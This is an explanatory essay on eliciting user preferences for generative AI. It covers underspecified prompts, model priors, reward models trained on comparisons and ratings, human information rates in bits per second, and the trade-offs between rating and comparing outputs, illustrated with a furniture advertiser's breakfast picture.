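# Eliciting what people want from generative AI, and why specifying it is a bottleneck

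## What does it mean to tell a generative model what you want?

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new text, images, sound or code. A person steers it with a prompt, usually a request of a sentence or two in ordinary language. Chatbots and image generators both work this way.

One prompt permits many outputs, and pictures show most easily why. Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, engineers add random noise to real images, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can take it away again. To make a new picture it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. (Language models have their own source of variety: they assign a probability to every possible next word and draw one, so a second run can go another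 way.)

A picture also can't leave anything blank, so the model has to settle details that the prompt never mentioned. If there is a table in the picture, it has a colour. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) give an example in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, where the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter. They trained a second model to answer questions about the final image from the generator's internal state partway through its 28 steps. Layout, lighting and viewpoint seemed to settle early, while colours, clothing and textures became readable later.

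*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. Among many other things, the request leaves open what the family is eating and what wood the table is made of. The table probably matters much more than the food if the picture is for a furniture advertisement, and much less if it is for a cookbook. The advertiser and the cookbook editor might type exactly the same words, and a model given only those words can't tell the two requests apart.

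### Preference, utility and specification

The advertiser has a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparisons, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". They are subjective in that they belong to a particular person, so the advertiser can prefer one breakfast picture to another without the first being better in any general sense.

Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an output. One should not read too much into the exact figure, because several sets of numbers fit the same choices. In Arbital's explanatory article *Utility function*, for example, the value someone sets on chocolate ice cream can shift to €8.10 without changing any of their observable choices.

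Pranav M R and colleagues use a simple version that works well for pictures. They break a full description of the wanted image into details, and give each detail a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance. Utility is then the weighted share of details that come out right:

U = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here w is a detail's weight, and c is 1 if the output has the detail and 0 if it lacks it. Suppose the advertiser's weights are 0.9 for an oak table in full view, 0.5 for morning light and 0.1 for pancakes. A picture with the table and the light, but toast instead of pancakes, scores 1.4/1.5, or 0.93. A picture with the light and the pancakes, but a tablecloth down to the floor, scores 0.6/1.5, or 0.40. If the cookbook editor reverses the weights for the table and pancakes, the two pictures swap scores. Real taste is surely less simple than this (dark wood might look right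 only in bright light), but the example shows how one output can be nearly perfect for one person and poor for another who made the same request.

Nobody can observe the advertiser's weights directly, so they have to be elicited. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to reveal what they want. A specification is a statement of what an output should be like, in words, examples, scores or code; a prompt is one kind. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes good elicitation as minimizing a weighted sum of two quantities. These are the communication cost, which is the time and effort a person spends conveying what they want, and the mismatch between what the person wanted and what the model does. For a single output, that mismatch is the fidelity error, here the distance between the picture the advertiser gets and the one they wanted.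 Writing three pages about the table may well reduce the error but take more effort than the improvement is worth.

A request is underspecified when several different outputs would satisfy it but not all of them are wanted. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes an incomplete request as one that is consistent with many complete intentions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as the omission of *essential* requirements, so the breakfast request can leave out the number of spoons without being underspecified if the advertiser has no opinion about them. But people also leave out things they care about. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, review evidence that users consistently struggle to write prompts and give too little detail.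 Human-computer interaction researchers call the gap between what someone intends and the prompt they write the "gulf of envisioning".

### What fills the gaps

When the advertiser says nothing about the table, the model's prior determines it. The prior is what the model assumes about the person or the task before anyone tells it anything specific, and it comes from training. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) builds a small mathematical model of this process. The user sends a signal about what they want, and a more informative signal takes more effort. The AI then combines the signal with its prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence. If the user sends nothing, the output comes from the prior alone.

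This is why a good prompt can be short. Pranav M R and colleagues cite a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a perfectly accurate map had to be as large as the empire. Similarly, a prompt that fixed every shadow and texture might need as much detail as the pixels themselves, and almost nobody needs such a prompt. They call good prompts "abstractive" because such prompts state what is essential and leave the rest implicit.

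A prompt can safely omit a detail if the person doesn't care about it, as with the spoons, or if the model would have got it right anyway. Nobody needs to ask for chairs, or for a family made up of people. So the advertiser might need to add only a few words, such as "with the whole oak table in view". Omitting a detail causes problems only when the person cares about it and the model's prior gets it wrong, but the person writing the prompt often can't tell in advance which details those are.

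Yang and colleagues measured how well a model's prior fills in what a text prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, like a warning about the weather. Of the requirements that came from developers' existing prompts, the models met 65.2% without being asked, so developers may not have needed to write many of them down. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The gap between the two kinds of requirement is likely to last longer, because a prior is better at supplying what nearly everyone wants than what depends on the case.

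Specifying every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem, at least with those models. Performance fell by as much as 19% as requirements were added. Relying on the model's defaults was risky too. When developers moved to a new version of a model, behaviour they had never specified was almost twice as likely to get much worse as behaviour they had specified.

The prior also tends to fill a gap the same way every time. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) shows this for web pages, pictures of a cat curled up beside a teddy bear, and 3D models of folding chairs. Its cleanest test used weather reports, because the researchers could compare them with real weather in ten cities. Reports that a model wrote from the prompt alone covered 21% of the combinations of conditions that occurred. When the researchers first drew a combination from statistics on a reference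 collection, and had the model only write it up, coverage rose to 68%. The model could already write the rarer reports, but it hardly ever did until someone specified them.

An image generator may not produce what someone wants even when the prompt specifies it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four image generators for a bride beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four drew a white couple, though the prompt contained nothing about race. The study then tested prompts that named the missing attribute. It used scenes chosen because one generator, Qwen-Image, leaned towards a stereotype in them, so the results do not describe requests in general. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for requests that contradicted it. A prompt for "a woman mover" produced a man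 in every image sampled. An advertiser who wants an unusual table may face a milder version of this problem, and have to counteract the model's defaults as well as supply missing details.

### One person's taste and everyone's

Part of the prior comes from what existing pictures and texts look like. Another part comes from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes in stages. Developers first train the model on good answers that people wrote. Then they show human annotators two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better, since choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an output. Finally, they adjust the generator so that its outputs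 score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Ziems and colleagues trace the method from simple robotics and Atari games in 2017 to general language tasks in 2022, and developers now tune image generators in a similar way. The judgments usually come from many people, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure as pooling them and fitting a single reward model.

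So the model fills in the advertiser's breakfast picture according to, roughly, a population's taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that preferences can belong to a group as well as to a person. But a population's average preference can be a poor guide to what one person wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simple example. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average favours directness, and the 40% get a model that suits them badly. Someone in the minority on tone, length and formality gets a model that suits them badly on all three. There may be nobody who matches the average on everything.

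If people's tastes in pictures barely varied, pooling their ratings would lose little. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of roughly 5,000 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. They then tested existing reward models on people whose ratings they had held back. Rankings from the best model, HPSv3, correlated at 0.51 with the average rating and at 0.40 with individuals' ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). Some of that gap would appear even if everyone had identical taste, because averaging cancels out careless ratings. The 0.40 correlation shows that knowing what people in general like helps predict what one person likes, but it still leaves a lot unexplained, which for the advertiser could include the table.

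### Comparing, rating and describing

A system that receives an incomplete request can fill in whatever the user left open without eliciting anything, and keep its choice unless the user objects. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of tools for creating things with AI, calls this "default and edit". It also lists systems that offer a few candidates to pick from and systems that ask questions, a subject with its own literature. Most ways of getting information from a person involve having them compare, rate or describe.

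In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two outputs is better. Shown two breakfast pictures, the advertiser might choose the second. That takes only a moment, but the reason for the choice remains unknown. Perhaps the second picture showed more of the table or had nicer light.

A rating scores one output on a fixed scale. In the study by Maerten and colleagues, people moved a slider along five labelled points, from "bad" to "excellent". The advertiser might rate a picture "fair". This gives some idea of how far the picture falls short, which a comparison does not, but neither shows what to change.

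A description puts the preference into words, such as "Show the whole oak table, and put less food on it." It conveys the reason for the preference, and a model can act on it directly. A person can also give a description before any picture exists, whereas comparing and rating require time and effort to inspect and judge what the model made. But a description contains only what the person thought of mentioning and managed to express. All three methods are limited by how fast people can convey information.

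Better models will change this balance in places. A stronger prior gets more of the unstated details right, and a model that follows instructions better gets more of the stated ones right. But the user still has to say that this particular breakfast is there to sell a table. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people write instructions for long projects, treats the need to communicate desired outcomes as lasting, whatever happens to the models' other limitations.

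## How much information can a person convey, and how much is needed?

Comparing, rating and describing all convey information, which engineers measure in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when yes and no are equally likely. If the advertiser in the breakfast example is as likely to want an oak table as a pine one, the answer to "Is it oak?" conveys one bit. If the model already has the information that the firm sells only oak, the answer conveys zero bits.

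More generally, an answer that had probability P conveys −log₂ P bits. *Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on theories of human-computer interaction, takes this formula from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. An answer with a one-in-eight chance conveys 3 bits because it takes three halvings to narrow eight equally likely possibilities down to one. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all possible answers, weighted by their probability. Informally, it is how uncertain someone is before they hear the answer. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict.

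### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The estimate of one bit per character is well below the 4.7 bits carried by a letter picked at random from the alphabet because English is very predictable. A reader who has seen the start of a sentence can often guess the next letter. Typists also rely on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when copying random characters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters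 in the next second, which is about 10 bits per second because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰.

Most people type more slowly than that. The New York Times (2024) cites a study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same method. The typist in the example also has the text in front of them, while someone asking for a picture has to decide what to say. So 10 bits per second is better read as a ceiling for typed requests than as a typical rate.

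Zheng and Meister collected estimates for many other activities, using laboratory experiments, memory contests and world records:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | 2 to 10 equally likely lights | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
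| Following a talk in English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | recordings of speech | 39 |
| Recognizing drawings of objects | half a second of viewing | 30 to 50 |

Slow fingers don't seem to explain these numbers. The holder of the blindfolded cube record spent almost as long studying the cube as solving it, though studying required little movement. If hands were the main limit, we would expect studying to take much less time.

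The figures at the bottom of the table are well above 10, but some of them are overestimates. Zheng and Meister point out that the 39 bits for speech don't account for much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites the same 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech, but about 13 for its words. The reading figure is based on the assumption that readers take in new letters with every glance. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second at 1 bit per character. The figure for drawings is harder to dismiss. Most viewers could name two objects after half a second, and picking two nouns from a vocabulary of a thousand takes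 20 bits. But this rate is for a short burst, and the calculation leaves out the time people needed to name what they saw.

Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two. A range of 5 to 50 bits per second might be a fairer summary than 10, but even 50 is tiny next to the roughly one billion that they estimate the senses take in.

### What counts as information?

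A person's movements contain far more than 10 bits per second if measured finely enough. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle gives the example of recording 14 groups of joints 10 times a second, with only 10 possible positions for each group. Describing a person's posture this way takes about 465 bits per second, and recording each joint to the nearest degree would take more.

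Zheng and Meister agree that the total depends on how finely one measures, so they count only differences that matter to a task. If the task is typing, it matters which key the typist hits, but not whether they hold it down for 91 or 92 milliseconds. This seems reasonable, but it means the 10 bits describe a person doing a particular task, and a different task could give a different number. When someone tells a model what they want, only the bits that change which output they get count.

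The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out unconscious control of movement. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the two think this control engages most neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* reports Meister's reply that fast unconscious processing is possible in principle but that nobody has produced a proven counterexample.

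Zheng and Meister also try to estimate how much unconscious learning adds, using experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes limited the angles the kittens saw to about 40 degrees out of 180. Even if a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a decent argument about learning, but it has little bearing on balance, where the body has to respond to new information all the time. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski may well be right about balance.

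The dispute matters little for elicitation. People mostly tell a model what they want through language and deliberate choices, and Sauerbrei calls the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Xie and Alanwar also use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

### Would a brain-computer interface help?

Elon Musk thinks hands and voices are the bottleneck. His company Neuralink is developing brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity and translate it into text or commands. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." If he is right, the advertiser might already have a detailed breakfast scene in mind, and a good enough implant could send it straight to the image generator.

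Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through such an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. They use "Musk illusion" for the feeling that the rate is higher, which arises because a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second and so feels able to have them all at once. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* quotes another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, who also suspects that neural engineering may never overcome the limit.

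The brain-computer interfaces that Zheng and Meister describe are slower than their expert typist. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. In a pointing task, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for Brainfingers and about 5 to 6 for the mouse. These early devices don't show how fast a good one could be, so the results can't settle the argument.

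Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, is more careful, separating three quantities often lumped together as "bandwidth": the neural activity an implant can record, the smaller number of states software can tell apart within that activity, and the still smaller amount a person can form, confirm and express. Jiang expects better implants to bring real gains at first, because they can bypass damaged nerves, correct errors and predict the next word. After that, Jiang expects the limit to be increasingly how fast a person can work out what they mean and confirm it.

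Confirming is important because, as Jiang notes, the brain may prepare a word that is only one of several candidates, or prepare an action and then cancel it. An implant might pick up the advertiser's brief interest in a dark walnut table a second before they remember that the firm doesn't sell walnut. A system that acted on every such impulse would be faster, but it wouldn't be doing what the advertiser wanted.

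Jiang's argument isn't conclusive, because the existing measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, and Jiang grants that a faster inner stream of plans remains possible. Unconfirmed signals can also be useful. If a device could detect that the advertiser's brain responded more favorably to one picture than another, a system could treat this as weak evidence of their taste, as it might a long look or a click. So even if Jiang is right about how fast people can give instructions, a system might learn about them somewhat faster.

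### How much can one answer convey?

The advertiser won't be using an implant and will have to convey what they want by ordinary means. The calculations from here on are illustrations, and the figures for the advertiser's pictures and timings are invented.

A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it conveys at most 1 bit. A choice of one picture out of four conveys at most 2 bits, and a rating on a five-point scale at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A response reaches its limit only if all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If the system is already 90% sure which picture the advertiser will prefer, the comparison conveys at most 0.47 bits, the same as the biased coin.

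Mistakes reduce the amount further. Suppose the advertiser picks the picture they really prefer only 75% of the time, perhaps because they are in a hurry or the two pictures are close. After hearing their answer, the system still doesn't know whether it is one of the mistakes. That remaining uncertainty is the entropy of an event with a 75% chance:

−(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits

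The comparison therefore conveys about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits, so about five of them convey as much as one reliable comparison. Statistical models fitted to many comparisons can allow for such mistakes. At 90% accuracy a comparison conveys 0.53 bits, so some extra care from the person can add a lot of information.

Mistakes reduce the information in ratings in the same way. If the advertiser gives the score they mean half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, 2 bits of uncertainty remain about the score they meant, and the rating conveys about 0.3 bits rather than 2.3. Real mistakes are more likely to land on a neighbouring score, which loses less information.

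At 1 bit per character, a 100-word description contains about 500 bits, as much as 500 perfect comparisons, but it may convey much less about what the advertiser wants. The 500 bits measure how hard the text is to predict, and the wording of a request could be very hard to predict even when a model can predict almost exactly what the advertiser wants.

For example, the phrase "with the whole oak table in view" has seven words, so it contains about 35 bits. If one in 40 of the model's breakfast pictures shows a whole oak table, the phrase narrows down the pictures by log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Most of the other 30 bits only distinguish this wording from others that would have given the advertiser the same picture, such as "make sure we can see all of the table, which is oak."

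Requests for things the model would have drawn anyway, such as chairs, convey almost nothing about what the advertiser wants, however long they are. Repeating a request also adds little. A 100-word paragraph might contain only four or five requests that change the picture, and convey perhaps 20 bits about the advertiser's preference.

Some information also gets lost because people use words differently. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook, a table of meanings that the speaker and the listener share. The word "car" is short because the listener already knows what a car is. But people's codebooks don't match perfectly. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin". The advertiser's meaning of "oak" probably matches the model's, but their meanings of "cosy" could differ more.

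Even so, words can be much faster than comparisons. An average typist needs about 8 seconds to type the oak-table phrase. At 75% accuracy, conveying the same 5.3 bits would take 28 comparisons, or nearly two minutes at 4 seconds each, even if the system chose each pair of pictures perfectly. The advantage depends on the advertiser knowing they want the whole table in view and being able to say so.

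### How much is missing?

How many bits the advertiser needs to convey depends on what the model would do without them. Let p be the fraction of the model's outputs, for the request as it stands, that would satisfy the person. The missing information is then

missing bits = −log₂ p

If half of the possible outputs are acceptable, 1 bit of information is missing. If one in a thousand is acceptable, about 10 bits are missing, and if one in a million is, about 20. Zheng and Meister make the same calculation for the game Twenty Questions, in which one player asks yes/no questions to identify what the other is thinking of. The answer to each well-chosen question halves the possibilities, so twenty questions can pick out one thing from about a million.

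For someone who would accept one output in a million, supplying the 20 missing bits takes 20 perfect comparisons, 9 perfect five-point ratings or just over 100 comparisons at 75% accuracy. A system reaches these minimums only if every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly, and a comparison between two random breakfast pictures probably won't do that.

Twenty bits is very little compared with the information in a picture. Xie and Alanwar mention a compression method that stores a caption and a rough sketch of an image's contents, then uses a diffusion model to redraw the rest. It needs about 0.003 bits per pixel, or 3,000 bits for a million-pixel picture. The advertiser needs to convey far less because a great many pictures would sell the table, and any of them will do. If the advertiser became fussier, p would fall and the number of missing bits would rise.

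A better prior raises p. Suppose that one in 10 of the model's breakfast pictures has an oak table, one in 4 shows the whole table and one in 2 has morning light. If these details are independent, one picture in 80 has all three, and 6.3 bits are missing. Now the advertiser adds "for a furniture catalogue". A model trained on catalogue pictures might show the whole table half the time and an oak table one time in 5. One picture in 20 is now right, and 4.3 bits are missing. If the model also has access to the firm's previous orders, it might use the right wood nine times in ten and show the whole table just as often. Then about 40% of its pictures are right, although the light is still right only half the time, and 1.3 bits are missing.

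Each time context doubles p, the probability the machine assigns to the user's request, the user has to convey one bit less. That context can come from the prompt, from memory or from training. People also save effort this way when they talk to each other. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly discussed the same abstract figures. At first they described one figure as a skater with both arms stretched out in front, but after several rounds they just called it "the ice skater". Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person asking a robotic exoskeleton for a drink with the words "Siri: sip beer", which would be enough if the machine could predict what its user was likely to ask for.

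A prior that is better for most people can be worse for others. Suppose a style of illustration makes up a tenth of a model's outputs. Someone who wants that style has to supply about 3.3 bits of information to get it. If the developers then tune the model towards the average taste, and the style falls to one output in a thousand, the same person has to supply about 10 bits, even though the typical user can now say less.

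The formula also assumes that the model uses the information it receives. The image generator that drew a man every time for "a woman mover" already had the necessary information in its prompt, so sending that information faster, or through an implant, would not have helped.

### When does speed matter?

For a single picture, typing speed probably matters very little. The average typist conveyed 5.3 useful bits in 8 seconds with the oak-table phrase, and at that rate 20 missing bits would take half a minute. If the advertiser spends twenty minutes, most of that time must go to other things, such as looking at the model's attempts, noticing that a tablecloth hides the table or deciding whether they like the light. That fits Jiang's view that forming and confirming an intention takes longer than transmitting it.

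Comparing long outputs is also slow because people have to read them. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which models how people and AI agents work together, treats the time an exchange takes as the time the person spends sending information plus the time they spend receiving it. Sending time is the amount of useful information divided by how fast the person can send it (up to about 20 bits per second for speech). Receiving time is the amount of information divided by how fast they can read, listen or look. Suppose someone compares two 200-word drafts of a letter. At 238 words a minute, they read for about 100 seconds and then convey at most 1 bit with a click. Twenty such comparisons would take over half an hour, and a faster way to click would save only a few seconds.

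Speed starts to matter when a project involves many decisions that the model can't guess. Suppose a large program requires 2,000 independent choices, and the model lacks 2 bits of information about each. A person who already knows all the answers and types them at the rate of the oak-table phrase would take about 100 minutes to convey the 4,000 bits. Dictating at 160 words a minute would take a little over half an hour. Either time would be halved if the model could guess half of the missing information.

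It also matters for people who can't easily type or speak. Conveying 20 bits takes about 50 seconds with the Brainfingers interface, at roughly 0.4 bits per second, compared with about 4 seconds using a mouse. It matters too when the output is produced in real time. Someone steering a piece of music while it plays can convey at most about 100 bits in ten seconds, and the model has to fill in the rest even if they haven't finished.

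## What can be learned from comparisons and ratings?

One click on a breakfast picture conveys very little, but a system can combine many clicks to estimate how much the advertiser values each picture. To do this, it needs a rule that connects these values, or utilities, to choices and allows for mistakes.

### From choices to utilities

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a rule for how people choose between two options. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which each output has a fixed utility for a person, but the person perceives it with some random error. They choose whichever output seems better at that moment. The errors follow a bell curve, so small ones are common and large ones are rare. Errors therefore rarely change the choice when one output is much better than the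 other, but the choice is close to a coin toss when the two are nearly equal.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a very similar model with a simpler formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two outputs, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the utilities are equal, the chance of preferring A is 50%. If u_A is 1.1 higher than u_B, the chance is 75%, and if it is 2.2 higher, the chance is 90%. Adding 5 to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities.

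In practice, the system has the person's choices and must estimate the utilities from them. For any set of utilities, the formula gives a probability for each choice the person made. The product of these probabilities is called the likelihood, and the best-fitting utilities are the ones that make it highest.

Suppose the advertiser compares three pictures. A shows the whole oak table, B shows half of it, and in C a cloth covers it. They see each pair four times, scattered among other pairs. A beats B three times out of four, B beats C three times out of four, and A beats C three times out of four. Here is how well three sets of utilities fit those twelve choices:

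| Utilities of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.00024 |
| 1.1, 0, −1.1 | 75% | 75% | 90% | 0.00081 |
| 0.76, 0, −0.76 | 68% | 68% | 82% | 0.00101 |

The likelihoods are all small because twelve choices can turn out in 4,096 ways. Gaps of 1.1 match the results for A against B and B against C exactly. But they imply that A beats C nine times in ten, and A lost one of its four comparisons with C. The best fit narrows both gaps to 0.76, which makes that loss less surprising.

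A computer can find the best fit by adjusting the utilities a little at a time until no adjustment raises the likelihood. With only twelve choices, the result would be very uncertain. To measure this kind of uncertainty, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, drew 500 random resamples of its comparisons and refitted the model to each.

Reward models usually use the same formula, but a neural network calculates the utility from the request and the output instead of storing one number per picture. Developers adjust the network to make people's choices as likely as possible under the formula. The network can then score outputs that nobody has compared.

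The formula also works for larger sets. If someone picks one picture out of four, the chance of picking each is its exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) for all four. People can also rank outputs. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how the developers of InstructGPT, the model ChatGPT was based on, had people rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, although many of those follow from the others.

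The formula can't represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles may not matter much for simple judgments. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings, and each expert's choices formed such cycles in 0.1% to 4.5% of the sets of three. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high rates of inconsistency when qualified people compared complex, high-quality answers.

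### What goes wrong with ratings

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of outputs. Fifty images make 1,225 pairs to compare but need only 50 ratings. *DISRQAD* (2026), a collection of quality judgments on digitally enlarged images, treats choosing as easier than scoring for untrained people. But it used comparisons only on a pilot set of 50 images, to help select a rating method for the rest.

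People use rating scales differently, however. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time, even though they all had reference paintings for each score. Panels of five judged different categories of painting, which may account for some of the spread. An individual's scores also shift over time. Li, Liao and Holz (2025) point out in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* that recent experience strongly biases ratings. The advertiser might call a picture "fair" after a run of excellent ones and the same picture "good" after a run of poor ones.

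Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, work out when average ratings fail to reflect what people prefer. They criticize the usual way of comparing text generators, in which people rate a sample of each generator's outputs and the generator with the highest average rating ranks first. This method is sound only if people want the generator whose outputs have the highest average utility and the ratings measure that utility accurately. The first condition may not hold, since a company might reject any generator that occasionally produces offensive text, however good the rest of its output is.

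The ratings may not be accurate either. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and nobody can check whether the person giving the scores saw those steps as equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 papers that used such scales. In 31 of them, the researchers treated the steps as equal, and only one paper justified doing so.

Even if the steps are equal, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose the advertiser rounds utilities up to whole numbers. Every picture from generator X has a utility of 2.9, so they all get a 3. Half of generator Y's pictures have a utility of 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half have a utility of 3.1 and get a 4. X is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6, but Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3. This can happen only when the average utilities are within one step of each other, which is common because new generators are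 often only slightly better than old ones.

Averaging scores across people is also a problem because they use the scale differently. If one person keeps all their scores between 45 and 55 on a hundred-point scale and another uses the whole range, the second person will dominate the average, even if both feel equally strongly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on an earlier proof that averaging is safe if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives those the same two scores. That could work for translation, where researchers can supply a correct and an incorrect version as references, but not for stories, since there is no single best story.

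They tested these worries on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Earlier research led them to expect five results, such as readers preferring each model to the next smaller one. Ratings on a five-point scale recovered two of the five. All five appeared when readers instead saw samples from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to the other. The experiment assumes that the five expected results are true of these readers, which is fairly safe. Because the alternative asked about whole sources rather than single stories, the experiment can't show which fault of ratings made them miss the other three results.

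For a system that serves only the advertiser, differences between people don't matter. Uneven steps, rounding and drift still do.

### How often do the two forms disagree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons separately for the same answers from a small language model. They then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. These results differed from the direct comparisons for 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of a larger set judged by GPT-3.5.

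Most of these disagreements involved ties, so they are less serious than they sound. In 45% of the human pairs, one form produced a tie and the other produced a winner. Both forms produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and about a third of those (14.2% of all pairs) had opposite winners. A third is still a lot, since coin tosses would give opposite winners half the time. Part of it is probably ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority view of three others, the agreement was only 62.7%, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

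Whether people are asked to compare answers or rate them also seems to change what they pay attention to. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the one dense with information and found the other dull, while people rating the answers marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

Whether people are asked for comparisons or ratings affects which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons made by GPT-3.5 and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with another model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. A developer who trains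 and tests with the same form of question may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the same experts both rated and compared the same 150 paintings. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement between experts, comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings scored 0.697. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing them directly, and on 28.7% of the same pairs when the researchers worked out a winner from their ratings. The experts rated first and compared two days later, so familiarity with the paintings may have slightly raised agreement in the comparisons.

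The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings took about 7. Each viewing took roughly as long either way, but there were far more pairs than paintings. If the advertiser has fifty pictures and ten minutes, rating them all and then comparing the best few probably makes more sense than comparing every pair.

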